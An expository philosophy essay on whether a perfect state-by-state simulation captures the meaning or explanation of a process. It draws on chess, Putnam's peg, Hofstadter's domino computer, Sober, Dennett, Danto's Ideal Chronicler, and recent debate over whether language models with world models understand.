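# Simulation and Understanding: Whether Reproducing a Process Reproduces Its Meaning

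## What is being asked when a simulation is said to miss the meaning

A simulation is a process that someone runs to reproduce chosen features of another process, usually by having a computer calculate that process's successive states. Scientists use simulations to forecast the weather, study galaxies and epidemics, and follow the chemistry of single cells. Critics have long complained that a simulation can get every step of a process right and still miss its meaning, in the sense of what the process was for or why it went as it did. This complaint comes from the philosophy of science and of mind, and it is now common in artificial intelligence, where people ask whether a system that predicts text understands any of it.

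Suppose two people are playing chess in a café and a computer simulates the whole room, atom by atom. White moves the queen next to the black king, which stands in the corner. A white knight guards the queen, so the king cannot take it and Black's rook has to. The rook now blocks the king's only escape square, and the knight gives checkmate on the next move.

The simulation outputs a table that gives the position and velocity of every atom in the room at every small step of time. A ten-gram wooden queen has close to 10²⁴ atoms, so the table is extremely long, but suppose that every entry is correct. Such a description of every part at every moment, together with the rules that lead from one moment to the next, is a state-by-state account. A reader can find the position of every piece of wood on the board in it, but no line records that White sacrificed the queen to force mate.

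### Four questions about one game

Someone who objects that the table misses the meaning of the game may doubt, first, that it contains the reason for what happened. A reader can trace in the table how the queen ended up beside the king, as nerve cells fired, muscles contracted and fingers carried it there. A chess player would explain that White wanted to draw the rook onto that square. The player's explanation gives a purpose, which is what a thing or an act is for. The purpose here comes from White's intention, while a clock's comes from its designer and a heart's from natural selection.

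Much depends on what "contain" means. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, discusses a case similar to the café one, using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. A cell with exactly two of its eight neighbours on stays as it is; with exactly three, it is on at the next tick; otherwise it is off. This rule predicts every cell at every later moment without error. In principle, one could build a general-purpose computer out of clusters of cells that move across the grid, and so have the grid play chess against itself. Dennett quotes an estimate of about 10¹³ cells for a self-copying machine with such a computer inside it, which would need a screen three kilometres across if each cell were a millimetre wide. A viewer who didn't know such a thing could exist would see dots, but one who guessed that it was a chess computer, and worked out which clusters stood for which moves,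 could predict the next cluster by asking what a good move would be. The prediction might fail, since the program may play badly or stray debris may wreck the machine, but it avoids computing trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks.

Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the cell-by-cell list, whether or not anyone has found that description. The queen sacrifice is in the café table by that test, although no line states it. Anyone who still says the reason for the move is missing must want something more from the table, such as an explanation that a reader could follow.

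Biologists face this problem with whole-cell simulations, such as a 2012 model of the bacterium *Mycoplasma genitalium* and a 2026 model of a cell with a minimal set of genes, which follow individual kinds of molecule through a complete cell cycle. In *Simulating is not always understanding*, Gelens, Fábregas-Tejeda and colleagues (2026) argue that a run which matches the observations does not by itself show why the cell behaves as it does, because different mechanisms can produce the same output. They recommend comparing detailed models with simpler ones, as with the cell cycle in frog embryos, where a model with 13 adjustable parameters and another with three give nearly the same rhythm. The smaller model replaces a group of molecular reactions with a switch-like response that experimenters have measured directly. It shows that this switch, together with the production and breakdown of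 one protein, is enough to drive the rhythm, but explaining where the switch comes from requires the larger model. Gelens and colleagues accept that whole-cell models could also yield understanding, but this would take a similar analysis beyond running the simulation, which they say nobody has yet done.

A separate objection is that no game takes place inside the computer. This objection relies on the difference between a simulation and a duplicate, which is a second instance of the thing itself, with the same causal powers. Water swirling in a basin, an example from *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026), is a whirlpool, not a model of one. Similarly, a second café where two more people made the same moves on a wooden board would duplicate the game. The computer does not duplicate the café, but it is disputed whether it must do so for a game to take place.

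Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, place several relations between loose resemblance and duplication:

- In an external simulation, an observer interprets the machine's states as standing for something else, as when a climate scientist reads certain numbers as air pressure.
- In an implementation, the machine's physical states change in step with those of a computation, over the whole range of possible inputs and not only in the one run that happened.
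- In what they call intrinsic realization, those states are also real causal divisions within the machine, and owe nothing to an observer's way of grouping them.

They conclude that if consciousness depends on causal organization of this kind, a machine that realizes the organization is conscious, whatever it is made of. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) takes the opposite side. Echoing John Searle's remark that a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet, it argues that a simulated storm is a different physical process from a storm, however detailed the simulation. The answer may well be different for chess, because a storm has to move air and water, while a game of chess doesn't need physical pieces.

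The atoms of the wooden queen do not alone make it a queen. If the café had lost the piece and the players were using a salt shaker, the atoms would be quite different but the mate would be the same. An identical carved queen on a shelf behind the counter attacks nothing. The obvious candidates for what else matters are the rules of chess, the players' agreement and the way they use the piece. The table also covers the players' brains, so a defender of the simulation can say that it includes their agreement. But the players learned chess somewhere else, years before the run began, and whether that history counts is an open question.

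When people say a simulation misses the meaning, they are using "meaning" in one of two senses. The meaning of a symbol or a state is what it is about. For example, the letter Q on a chess score sheet is about the queen. The meaning of an event is its significance in relation to reasons or other events, as when a commentator calls a sacrifice the point of the whole game. Computers raise the question about symbols sharply, because some pattern of charge in memory has to stand for the queen, and people disagree over whether the machine's own workings or the people who read it determine what that pattern stands for.

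The last question is whether the person running the simulation understands what it simulates. A technician who knows no chess could start the program and store the table. Understanding here means grasping why something is so, which a person shows by explaining it, answering what-if questions and applying the idea to new cases. Accounts differ on what more it requires, and Gupta and Pruthi (2026) decline to define it in *Beyond World Models* because philosophers have not agreed on a definition. The technician could not explain what would have happened if a bishop had been able to take the queen. The rook could then have stayed where it was and captured the knight, and the sacrifice would have failed. The technician could rearrange the simulated pieces and run the program again, but would need a chess player to read the second table. Gelens and colleagues similarly warn that a smoothly running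 simulation can give its makers a feeling of understanding that goes beyond anything they can explain.

Gupta and Pruthi themselves discuss world models, which are internal representations that track the objects of a domain, their states and the rules by which the states change. A world model of a board game includes the states of the squares but not the grain of the wood. Gupta and Pruthi argue that having such a model is not enough for human-level understanding, and one of their examples is a computer built from dominoes. The café table tracks far more states than such a model, but nobody has picked out the ones that matter to chess.

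### What "perfect" can mean

The café simulation is perfect by stipulation, but "perfect" needs a definition. *Testing BDI-based Multi-Agent Systems using Discrete Event Simulation* (2026) defines a simulation's fidelity as its degree of similarity to the real system. A simulation can be similar in many respects, and its builder chooses which to pursue by selecting the variables (temperature, say, but not colour) and the grain, which is the size of the smallest part that gets its own values.

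Weather models show how a simulation works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* describes the basic procedure: the program uses the values of all the variables at one time to calculate their values at the next time step, then repeats the calculation. Air is continuous, so modellers divide it into boxes first. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) uses a global grid whose columns are about 9 kilometres apart. According to *IFS*, a data guide from the German climate computing centre DKRZ, the grid has 6,599,680 columns of 137 levels each, or about 904 million boxes. A box has one value for each variable, such as temperature or humidity.

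A cloud over a single street is smaller than a grid box, so the model can't represent it directly. Modellers use a simplified rule instead, called a parameterization. In the encyclopedia's example, the average humidity in a box of 100 square kilometres determines its average cloudiness, although the real relation is less exact. Weather on this scale is hard to forecast. When ECMWF upgraded its system in May, some of the improvements it announced addressed known problems with forecasting sudden, heavy, localised rain (ECMWF, 2026). The centre uses a coarser grid for longer forecasts, with a spacing of 36 kilometres for runs that reach 46 days or seven months ahead (ECMWF, 2025).

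A forecast could be perfect for averages over 9 kilometres and still not help a café owner decide whether to bring in the chairs. An atom-by-atom simulation of the café would reproduce the position of every atom, while a program that replays only the moves of a game played there would leave out the wood, the coffee and the players. Which copy is more faithful depends on what it is meant to reproduce. American Scientist's *Approximating Reality* (2023) reserves the word "emulation" for a perfect replica at all scales and all times, and notes that none exists. It adds that even an emulation would show only correlations, so a scientist would still have to build a simplified model to find the causes.

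### Language models and how people test them

Much of the present interest in these questions comes from language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple connected computing units. Each connection has a number, its weight, that sets its strength. A training algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them when the model makes mistakes, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains. In the first stage, pre-training, the model is trained to predict what comes next in a document from the part before it, as Anthropic's *The persona selection model* describes. The model gives a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. If it gave probability p to the one that actually came next, the error at that point is −log p, which is zero when p is 1 and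 grows as p shrinks. The model's loss is the average error over a large body of text.

Suppose the text is a chess book that prints the café game as far as the rook's capture. A model that gives the knight's mating move a probability of 0.9 as the next move has an error of about 0.1 (using natural logarithms). One that gives it 0.01 has an error of about 4.6, and training adjusts its weights to raise that probability. Nothing in this procedure refers to boards or queens. If the model comes to represent anything about chess, it does so because that helps it predict the text.

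Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes the second stage as reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones to teach the model to solve science problems, write code and act as a helpful assistant. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, nevertheless argues that most of the result comes from the predictor, and that the other methods mainly harness intelligence it gains from training on a very large body of data. The predictors are also improving quickly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

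To find out what such a system can do, people mostly use behavioural evaluations, which judge a system by its outputs on chosen inputs without inspecting how it produces them. An examiner might give a language model a hundred chess positions and count how often it finds the best move. The score is evidence about chess ability, but *Just aware enough* (2026) points out that constraints can keep a competent system from performing well, and that a system can succeed without the competence being tested. The pattern in the café game appears in many chess books, so a model could produce the mating move from memory. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists this kind of contamination, where test questions appear in the training data, among the reasons test results are a poor guide to performance in real use.

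### Why one answer does not bring the others

Even if the café table contains the reason for the sacrifice, in Dennett's sense, storing the table does not teach the technician anything about chess. Even if a real game goes on inside the computer, with simulated players who mean what they do, the technician still does not understand it, just as a waiter who has never learned the rules does not understand a game played in front of him. Understanding is also possible without any simulation. A strong player who reads the moves in a newspaper sees why White gave up the queen.

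The question of what makes a piece of wood a queen is independent in the same way. If the players' agreement makes it a queen, that answers the question for a wooden board but leaves open whether simulated players can agree on anything. Similarly, if a language model names the right move in every test position, that is good evidence that it can find moves, but it doesn't establish whether the model's internal states are about queens or only about the letter Q. Philosophers who accept the same test results disagree about this.

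The questions are sometimes connected. If simulated players have no intentions, then nobody inside the computer sacrificed anything, and the only purpose in the example belongs to the person in the real café. But an argument that moves from one question to another needs an extra premise. "The simulation is perfect, so it must understand" assumes that copying every atom accurately also reproduces understanding. "It is only a simulation, so it cannot understand" assumes that understanding is more like a storm, which isn't real when simulated, than like a game of chess, which is.

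## Why a complete physical account can leave out the explanation

A reader must know chess to learn from the café table why White gave up the queen. Philosophers have built a general argument on such cases. It relies on higher-level explanations, which use terms such as "prime", "war" or "intention" that do not occur in the physical description of the parts.

1. From a state-by-state account, a reader can work out the answer to every question about what happens next.
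2. Some questions about why a thing happened have answers only in terms of higher-level facts.
3. The account does not state those facts.
4. So an account can be complete about what happens and still not explain it.

The conclusion follows if the three premises are true, but each has critics. Most of the support for them comes from a few examples of uneven quality.

### Socrates, a peg, a copper atom and some dominoes

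An early example is in Plato's *Phaedo*, where Socrates is in prison in Athens awaiting execution. He recalls reading the philosopher Anaxagoras, who promised to explain everything by mind but then wrote only about physical causes such as air, ether and water. Socrates compares this to explaining why he is sitting in prison by describing how his bones and sinews let him bend his legs. He says the real causes are that the Athenians thought it best to condemn him and that he thought it best to stay and accept the penalty. Had he thought it best to escape, the same bones and sinews would have been in Megara or Boeotia long ago. He grants that he couldn't have stayed without them, but he distinguishes a cause from "the thing without which the cause could never be a cause".

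Bones and sinews are only part of a body, though. A state-by-state account of the prison would also include Socrates' brain, which would presumably have been different if he had decided to run instead of stay. Plato's example therefore counts against a physical explanation that covers only bones and sinews, but it leaves open whether a complete one would fail too.

In *Reductionism and the nature of psychology* (1973), the American philosopher Hilary Putnam described a board with a round hole one inch across and a square hole one inch on each side. A cubical peg measuring 15/16 of an inch on each side goes through the square hole because its sides are shorter than the hole's. It doesn't go through the round hole because its face measures about 1.33 inches from corner to corner (15/16 × √2), which is more than the hole's diameter. In principle, someone could also deduce that the peg jams by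 calculating the path of every particle in the peg and the board. Putnam held that this calculation, though physically complete, doesn't explain the result, because it buries the relevant facts (the peg is rigid and has certain dimensions) under a mass of irrelevant ones.

The geometry also applies to pegs that nobody has made. A cube with sides shorter than 1/√2 inch (about 0.71) would go through both holes, and a cube with sides longer than an inch would go through neither. The particle calculation covers only one peg, and a different peg would need a new calculation.

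In the first chapter of *The Fabric of Reality*, the physicist David Deutsch (1997) asks why one particular copper atom sits at the tip of the nose of Winston Churchill's statue in Parliament Square in London. He answers that Churchill served as prime minister in the nearby House of Commons and helped the Allies win the Second World War, that people honour such leaders with bronze statues, and that bronze contains copper. A being with superhuman powers of calculation could follow all the atoms from their initial arrangement and learn that this one was bound, or likely, to end up there, but Deutsch says it would still not understand why the atom is there.

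In Deutsch's example, Churchill's career explains why there is copper at that spot, but not why this copper atom is there rather than another from the same batch of metal. Explaining that requires the atom's own route from the mine to the statue's nose, which a state-by-state account supplies. Deutsch wants to keep such explanations. He rejects reductionism, which he describes as the view that science explains things by analysing them into components, but he calls it an even greater error to accept only explanations in terms of larger systems. Scientists who did that would have to stop looking for the molecular origins of diseases.

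Philosophers of AI have taken up a case from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. In *I Am a Strange Loop* (2007), he imagines a computer built from dominoes. Each domino has a spring that stands it up again shortly after it falls, so a line of them can carry one signal after another. The lines can split, join and run in loops, and with the right timing such a network can carry out a computation. Hofstadter's network tests whether a number is prime, meaning divisible only by 1 and itself.

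To test 641, the operator places 641 dominoes in a row in the network's input area and tips over the first. One loop tests whether 2 divides the number, another tests 3, and so on. Testing the nine primes from 2 to 23 would be enough, since the next prime is 29 and 29 × 29 is more than 641. Each of the nine leaves a remainder. If any loop detects a divisor, a signal runs down a line called the divisor stretch; otherwise, it runs down the prime stretch.

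An observer who doesn't know what the machine is for points at a domino in the divisor stretch and asks why it never falls. One true answer is that the domino before it never falls, but that only raises the same question about the earlier domino. Hofstadter prefers the answer "Because 641 is prime".

Interventions, which deliberately change one factor to see what else changes, give a reason to agree with him. Replacing any domino with another of the same size and weight leaves the divisor stretch standing. Removing one domino from the input row and closing the gap makes the input 640, so the loop that tests for 2 finds a divisor and the signal goes down the other path. Both experiments alter a single domino, but only the second changes the number and the outcome.

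The primality of 641 explains the standing domino only if the network really carries out the test, and that depends on how the dominoes are arranged. If someone glued down a domino inside one of the loops, the machine might give wrong answers, and no one could use the primality of 641 to predict which stretch would fall. Hofstadter accepts this, and insists that no extra force is at work and that the overall arrangement of the dominoes determines what happens. He compares primality to the temperature of a gas, which engineers treat as a cause of its pressure although the gas consists only of molecules.

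*Going loopy over consciousness*, a review in Physics World, accepts the domino argument and concludes that it is arbitrary to regard explanations in terms of particles as more fundamental than others. It criticizes Hofstadter for later abandoning the argument, when he says that consciousness cannot push matter around because physical law is enough to determine what matter does. The review replies that physical laws can't push anything either, since they are only predictions and explanations.

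### How much the physical state settles

Nobody needs to know about primes to predict the dominoes. The philosopher of science Elliott Sober has stated exactly what it would mean for this to hold everywhere. Let P be the complete physical state of a system at one moment, M everything true of it at higher levels at the same moment, and B some later event. In Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*, physics is causally complete if

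Pr(B | P and M) = Pr(B | P).

Once someone knows the physical state, learning the higher-level facts does not change the probability of anything that happens later. The definition allows for random physical events, but if any occur, a state-by-state account gives only the probabilities of what happens next, and the first premise needs that qualification.

Sober derives the equation from an assumption that most opponents of reductionism share, which is that the physical facts at a moment fix the higher-level facts at that moment. If so, Pr(M | P) = 1. Since B must happen either with M or without it,

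Pr(B | P) = Pr(B | P and M) × Pr(M | P) + Pr(B and not M | P).

On the right-hand side, Pr(M | P) is 1 and the last term is 0, because M must be true whenever P is. This leaves the equation above.

In the café, M includes White's intention to draw the rook into the corner. Learning of this intention can't improve the forecast of someone who already knows the state of every atom, including those in White's brain. But someone who knows only the intention could forecast much better by also learning the state of the atoms, which might show that White is about to sneeze and knock over the board.

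Sober does not try to show that the physical facts fix all the others. In *Levels of Explanation*, Robertson and Wilson (2024) mention philosophers, including Nancy Cartwright and John Dupré, who argue that there is no evidence that higher-level phenomena reduce to physics even in principle, and some evidence that they don't. If these philosophers are right, a complete physical account of a war or a chess game may be impossible, in which case the question of what it leaves out doesn't arise. The account must also cover enough of the world. A table that covers only the café can't predict a telephone call from across town that ends the game. These worries hardly matter for the dominoes, because they fall by simple rules and a fence could keep everything else out.

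### Whether the particle story also explains

More of the dispute concerns the claim that certain why-questions have only higher-level answers. The usual argument for this claim relies on multiple realisability. A higher-level property is multiply realisable if any of several different physical conditions would be enough for a thing to have it. Sober adds that a thing has the property solely because of the physical condition it is in, and that we cannot tell which condition that is just from knowing that it has the property. Being a queen in a café chess game is such a property, since a salt shaker can replace the usual piece. Having a mind may be another, if silicon chips could do the work of nerve cells.

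Hofstadter gives an example from his childhood. At eight, he heard a Chopin étude on his parents' record player and fell in love with it. If his mother had lowered the needle a millisecond later, every air molecule in the room would have moved differently, but he would have heard the same music.

According to the argument from multiple realisability, the peg's particles are not the reason it jammed, because it would have jammed even with different particles or a different arrangement of them, provided it was rigid and had the same dimensions. Putnam thought that a more general explanation is objectively better, and he approvingly quoted Alan Garfinkel's remark that a good explanation still holds when its assumptions change slightly.

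Sober disagrees. Saying that the peg goes through only one of the holes because it is green explains nothing, since the colour has no effect on the result. The particles do have an effect, and Sober distinguishes telling the listener too much, by reciting their paths, from not explaining at all. He also points out a problem with testing the particles by asking what would have happened without them. A fair test would also ask what the peg would have done if its size had changed while all its particles stayed as they were. That is impossible, so the test can't show that the dimensions cause the result and the particles don't.

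The extra detail can also be worth having. In another of Sober's examples, cigarette smoke contains one of two substances that cause lung cancer, and one is more dangerous than the other. Suppose, with invented figures, that 40 per cent of smokers inhale the first substance, which gives them a 20 per cent risk, and that the rest inhale the second, with a risk of 5 per cent. The risk for smokers in general is

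0.4 × 0.20 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.11.

Someone who says a patient got cancer from smoking cites a cause that carries an 11 per cent risk. Naming the first substance identifies a cause that carries a 20 per cent risk, and it might also help a doctor choose a treatment if the two substances tend to produce different tumours. Sober concludes that an explanation can be good because it is general or because it is deep, and that no objective rule ranks either quality above the other.

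The smoking case differs from the peg because the two substances carry different risks, so it matters which one the patient inhaled. Any rigid cube of the same size jams in the same way, however its particles are arranged, so once we know the dimensions, knowing the arrangement adds nothing to our understanding of the jam. The dominoes are like the peg, because replacing one with another of the same kind changes nothing. Sober has shown that the particle story is an explanation, and that in medicine it may be the better one, but his example gives much less support to the claim that it is as good as the geometry for someone asking about the peg.

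Andrew Lugg, a philosopher at the University of Ottawa, had already attacked a different step in Putnam's reasoning. Putnam argues that one can deduce the jam from particle physics and still not have explained it. This step requires that explanations bring out the relevant features. In *Putnam on reductionism*, Lugg (1974) replies that one could drop this requirement and count every deduction as an explanation, with some more revealing than others. Putnam himself later said that he didn't care whether people called the particle story a non-explanation or a terrible explanation, which suggests that the choice of word matters little. Lugg and Putnam can agree that the calculation would not show a reader what matters about the peg, and the argument's conclusion becomes that a complete account may explain badly.

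Putnam had a second reason to think that the higher-level sciences are autonomous. He argued that the laws of a capitalist economy depend on conditions that are accidental from the standpoint of physics, so nobody can deduce those laws from physics alone. Lugg answers that the same is true within physics. Kepler's laws of planetary motion follow from Newton's laws only approximately, and only if the central body is much heavier than the others and all of them are far apart. Newton's theory does not require any solar system to meet these conditions. Similarly, the pressure of a gas depends partly on its container. Physicists still count both cases as reductions. A state-by-state account faces even less difficulty, because it already includes the mass of the sun and the walls of the container.

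Robertson and Wilson report that most philosophers of explanation now think the best explanation of a thing need not be the most fundamental one, and that explanations at different levels usually complement each other. If lightning started a bushfire, a discarded match almost certainly did not, but lightning and climate change can both explain the same fire. This view is weaker than the argument's claim that some questions have *only* higher-level answers. For single events, such as one peg jamming on one afternoon, the examples seem to support only the weaker claim.

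The stronger claim is more plausible when the question is about several cases together. Suppose a wooden peg and a plastic peg of the same size both jam. Sober says that one explanation covering both pegs and a separate particle history for each are equally legitimate, and that choosing between them is a matter of taste. But someone who asks why both pegs jammed wants to know what they have in common, and the two histories don't provide that until somebody compares them and notices the pegs' shared dimensions.

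### Reading the higher-level facts off the detail

A defender of the physical account can grant this and still deny that anything is missing. The length of the peg's side follows from the positions of its particles. Anyone can count the dominoes in the input row and look for divisors of that number. On this view, the account already contains the higher-level facts, and a reader only has to work them out.

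A toy system in *Reconciling emergences* (2020) shows how hard such facts can be to detect. With ten switches, each on or off, the parity is even or odd depending on how many are on. At each step, there is a 99 per cent chance that the system jumps at random to one of the 512 patterns with the same parity. Otherwise it jumps at random to one of the 512 with the opposite parity. Each switch on its own behaves like a fair coin, and knowing the present state of all ten doesn't help to predict the next state of any one of them. But someone who calculates the parity can predict the next parity correctly 99 per cent of the time.

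This supports the defender more than the critic. No single switch shows the regularity, but the full list of switches contains everything needed to find it. The reader still has to think of counting, and nothing in the list suggests that.

Reading a stock purchase or a queen sacrifice off a table of atoms is harder than counting, because it requires something like a dictionary that matches physical arrangements with higher-level terms. In *Special Sciences* (1974), the philosopher Jerry Fodor calls the entries bridge laws, and says that reducing a science to a lower-level one requires a bridge law for every term in its laws. Because of multiple realisability, the entry for "queen" would have to be "this arrangement of atoms, or that one, or that one", perhaps without end. Fodor denies that such a list could form part of a law of nature. Sober finds this unconvincing, since the law that water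 at a certain pressure boils above 100 °C also covers a long list of separate temperatures.

Even if Sober is right, the account does not include the dictionary. A state-by-state account would be just as complete if nobody had ever heard of chess. So the third premise is true if it means that the account does not explicitly state the higher-level facts. If it means that nobody could work them out from the account, it is probably false for the peg, and for the café it depends on whether a dictionary is possible. The primality of 641 is unusual because it is a truth of arithmetic and would hold even if there were no dominoes. The reader has to add that arithmetic to the account's statement that there are 641 dominoes in the row.

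*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) answers the defender with a story about Martians, developed from an objection by the philosopher Robert Nozick. The Martians are such good physicists that they can predict the movements of every particle on Wall Street. They know days in advance which ink marks will appear on the tape that records the closing Dow Jones average, yet they never think of anyone as believing or wanting anything. When they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors, they correctly predict the motions of his fingers on the telephone dial and the vibrations of his vocal cords. But indefinitely many other movements, including other people's, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. Dennett says that if the Martians don't see this, they have missed a real pattern. He compares them to someone who has not realised that different devices could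 serve as the spark plugs in an engine.

In Dennett's sequel, a Martian and a human compete at prediction. They overhear a Mrs Gardner say on the telephone that the caller is coming home within the hour with the boss and should pick up a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will soon stop in the drive and two people will get out, one holding a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after many calculations, including how the car will slow down at a junction five miles away to avoid a collision. The human's success looks like magic to the Martian. Dennett admits that the story has a flaw, because a Martian who bets against a human is already treating the human as someone with beliefs.

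The story is less of a problem for the defender than it seems. The Martians have all the data but haven't looked for the pattern. They could rerun their calculation for a million different finger movements, find that the market does the same thing each time, and begin to wonder why. By Dennett's later test, a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description of the data, so this one exists whether or not the Martians look for it.

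Dennett illustrates the test with a picture made of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety. Listing them one by one takes 900 bits. But most of the dots follow a rule (ten black, then ten white, and so on), so giving the rule and listing the exceptions takes far fewer bits. Two people may find different patterns in the same picture. One may use a simple rule that is often wrong, and the other a complicated rule that is wrong less often. Both could make money by betting on the next dot, and Dennett thinks there may be nothing to show that either is mistaken. If this is right, a state-by-state account contains many patterns, and which of them is the explanation depends on the question being asked, not on anything in the account.

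Sober objects to this whole line of defence on the grounds that capturing a pattern is describing something, and describing a fact is different from explaining it. A reductionist can agree that we need the language of brokers and orders to describe what all those finger movements have in common, and still maintain that physics explains each purchase.

This is fair for single purchases, but the pattern also shows which changes would have made a difference to the market. An order for 50,000 shares might have moved the price, while dialling with the other hand would not have. The domino experiments gave the same kind of information, which is a large part of what people want when they ask why something happened. A physicist could collect it by running the calculation for one alteration after another. But to sum up the results, the physicist would have to sort them into those in which the broker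 places the same order and those in which he doesn't, which requires the concept of an order. Much of the argument therefore seems to hold despite the objections.

### The dominoes and world models

At the 2026 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, Gupta and Pruthi used Hofstadter's dominoes to challenge a common view of AI systems. Many researchers take having a world model as a sign that a system understands. Gupta and Pruthi quote several of them, including the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who wrote in 2023 that language models build models of the world complex enough that, to some extent, they understand it. Gupta and Pruthi think AI systems may well come to understand, and object only to the idea that understanding consists in having a world model. Besides the dominoes, they discuss mathematical proofs and Bohr's theory of the atom.

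Researchers who look for world models inside a neural network usually look for states that mean something to people, such as the position of a car. For the domino computer, the obvious states are "standing" and "fallen", with rules for how one domino knocks over the next. A system with a perfect model of this kind could predict every fall. If asked why a certain domino in the divisor stretch stays up when the input is 641, it could trace the causes back from neighbour to neighbour and conclude that the falls started by the first domino never reach this one. Gupta and Pruthi argue that this tracing would never reveal that the reason is a property of the number.

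An obvious reply is that the system is tracking the wrong states, and that "641 is prime" should be a state in its own right, with links to the dominoes. Gupta and Pruthi raise this reply and accept that it would answer their criticism, but they object that it would make the thesis that world models amount to understanding impossible to refute. If mathematical properties, motives and historical background can all count as states, defenders of the thesis can add another state whenever a world model fails to capture some piece of understanding. They also consider the reply circular, because it puts the understanding into the states and then finds it there.

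The charge that the thesis becomes unfalsifiable works against anyone who adds states after each failure, but it is weaker against someone who names the states beforehand. For example, the claim that a particular network tracks whether its input is prime could easily be false. Researchers could test it by finding an internal state that differs between prime and non-prime inputs, altering it, and checking whether the network's prediction about the divisor stretch changes. Similarly, Newtonian mechanics lets a physicist suppose any force, but the claim that gravity weakens with the square of the distance can be tested. Gupta and Pruthi's rejoinder therefore counts against the general thesis but not against specific claims about specific systems.

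The dominoes provide a better objection to the enriched model. The prime stretch falls exactly when the input is prime, so the machine already has a state that tracks primality, yet hardly anyone would say that it understands why the other stretch is still standing. Adding the same state to an AI system's world model would not by itself achieve more. To answer the observer, the system would also have to connect primality with divisors, divisors with the loops that test for them, and the loops with what would have happened if the input had been 640. Gupta and Pruthi's definition allows a world model to include those connections as further states and rules. But then having a world model is weak evidence that a system understands the dominoes. One would have to test whether it can use the connections to explain the standing domino and to predict what a different input would do.

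## What a perfect record of history leaves out

Historians often describe an event by what came of it. Such a description depends on later events, unlike a description of a domino as standing. In the 1960s the American philosopher Arthur Danto argued that this is why even a perfect record of events would fall short of a history.

Danto imagined an Ideal Chronicler who knows everything the moment it happens, even in other people's minds, and instantly writes it down. In May 1618, Protestant rebels threw two Catholic governors and their secretary out of a window of Prague Castle. The Chronicler would record the fall and the thoughts of everyone in the room, but he couldn't write that the Thirty Years War had begun, because nobody could know in 1618 that the fighting would last until 1648. Similarly, he couldn't record Isaac Newton's birth as the birth of a famous scientist.

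Danto called "The Thirty Years War began in 1618" a narrative sentence, one that refers to at least two events at different times but describes only the earlier one. Haddock points out in *Danto's Dialectic* that such a sentence is true only if the later event takes place, so nobody can establish it just by watching the earlier one. Van den Akker discusses the example of Jones planting a rose in *Knowledge and Narrative*. A neighbour could see that Jones is planting a rose, but nobody could know that it is a prize-winning rose until it has won a prize. Historians use such sentences all the time, as did Deutsch when he explained why the copper atom is in Churchill's statue by saying that Churchill helped to win the war.

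Danto concluded that nobody can describe an event completely. A complete description would place the event in every story it belongs to, and some of those stories haven't ended yet. He added that people choose how to organise events into stories, which brings in "an element of sheer arbitrariness". Van den Akker thinks the discipline of history limits this freedom, because historians must use sound methods and be consistent with other historians' accounts.

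### Unsettled outcomes and missing concepts

Northcott (2026), in *What did Danto show?*, agrees that the Chronicle would be inadequate as history but denies that this sets history apart from science. He distinguishes two causes of the inadequacy. The outcome may not be settled yet, or people may lack a concept they need to describe what they observe.

Danto discussed only unsettled outcomes. He assumed that the future is open, so that in 1618 there was not yet any fact about whether a thirty-year war had started. Biologists face the same difficulty when a group of animals splits off from its population, because the group may or may not become a new species. Northcott cites Dennett's remark that nobody can tell at the time that speciation is occurring.

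In other cases, everything relevant has already happened. In 1831, Charles Darwin and the geologist Adam Sedgwick spent hours looking for fossils in Cwm Idwal, a valley in north Wales. Neither noticed the scored rocks and perched boulders left by glaciers, although by 1842 Darwin thought the evidence of glaciers there was as plain as the evidence of fire in a burnt-down house. Astronomers likewise took photographs that included black holes before anyone had the concept of a black hole.

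Learning more about the present usually makes it easier to explain what is going on, but Northcott argues that in these cases it doesn't help until the outcome has occurred or the concept exists. He thinks this matters little in practice, since everybody knows that some explanations have to wait. His argument that history has no special status seems convincing, because explanations in the biology and astronomy examples have to wait too, but it doesn't refute Danto's point about the record itself.

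### Carrying the run past 1648

A simulation of Europe that started in 1618 and ran past 1648 would contain the later events, so the outcome would be settled. Danto's Chronicle also eventually includes later events. Haddock observes that only its latest entries lack a recorded future. The Chronicle never contains a narrative sentence, but a historian could apparently write one from two of its entries.

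Virmajoki (2025) argues in *Defeating the Ideal Chronicler* that Danto's thought experiment confuses the properties of events with relations between them, which is a reason to think that two entries are enough. The preprint *Philosophy of History Confusing Properties, Relations, Truth, and Knowledge* defends this view by comparing narrative sentences with "V is the father of U". V becomes a father when U is born, although no property of V changes at that moment. In the same way, the later course of the war related the events in Prague to 1648 without changing what happened in 1618. The philosopher Paul Roth, to whom the preprint responds, holds that truths about a past moment keep accumulating after it has passed. On either view, a run that covers both dates contains what makes the sentence true.

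Unlike the Chronicler, a simulator also has the rules that lead from one state to the next. If those rules leave nothing to chance and the data for 1618 are complete, someone could run the simulation ahead of events and write in 1618 that a thirty-year war has begun. If chance plays a part, runs from the same starting point will diverge. In one run, the rebels might lose within two years and the fighting might stop there, so the fall from the window would have begun only a short revolt.

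A missing concept is harder to supply. As with the café table, a reader without the right concept would not find a war in the simulation, however long it ran. Finer detail wouldn't help, but a well-chosen display might. If Darwin and Sedgwick could have watched a simulation of Cwm Idwal from the last ice age onwards, they would have seen ice dragging boulders across the rock and might have worked out the idea of a glacial valley themselves.

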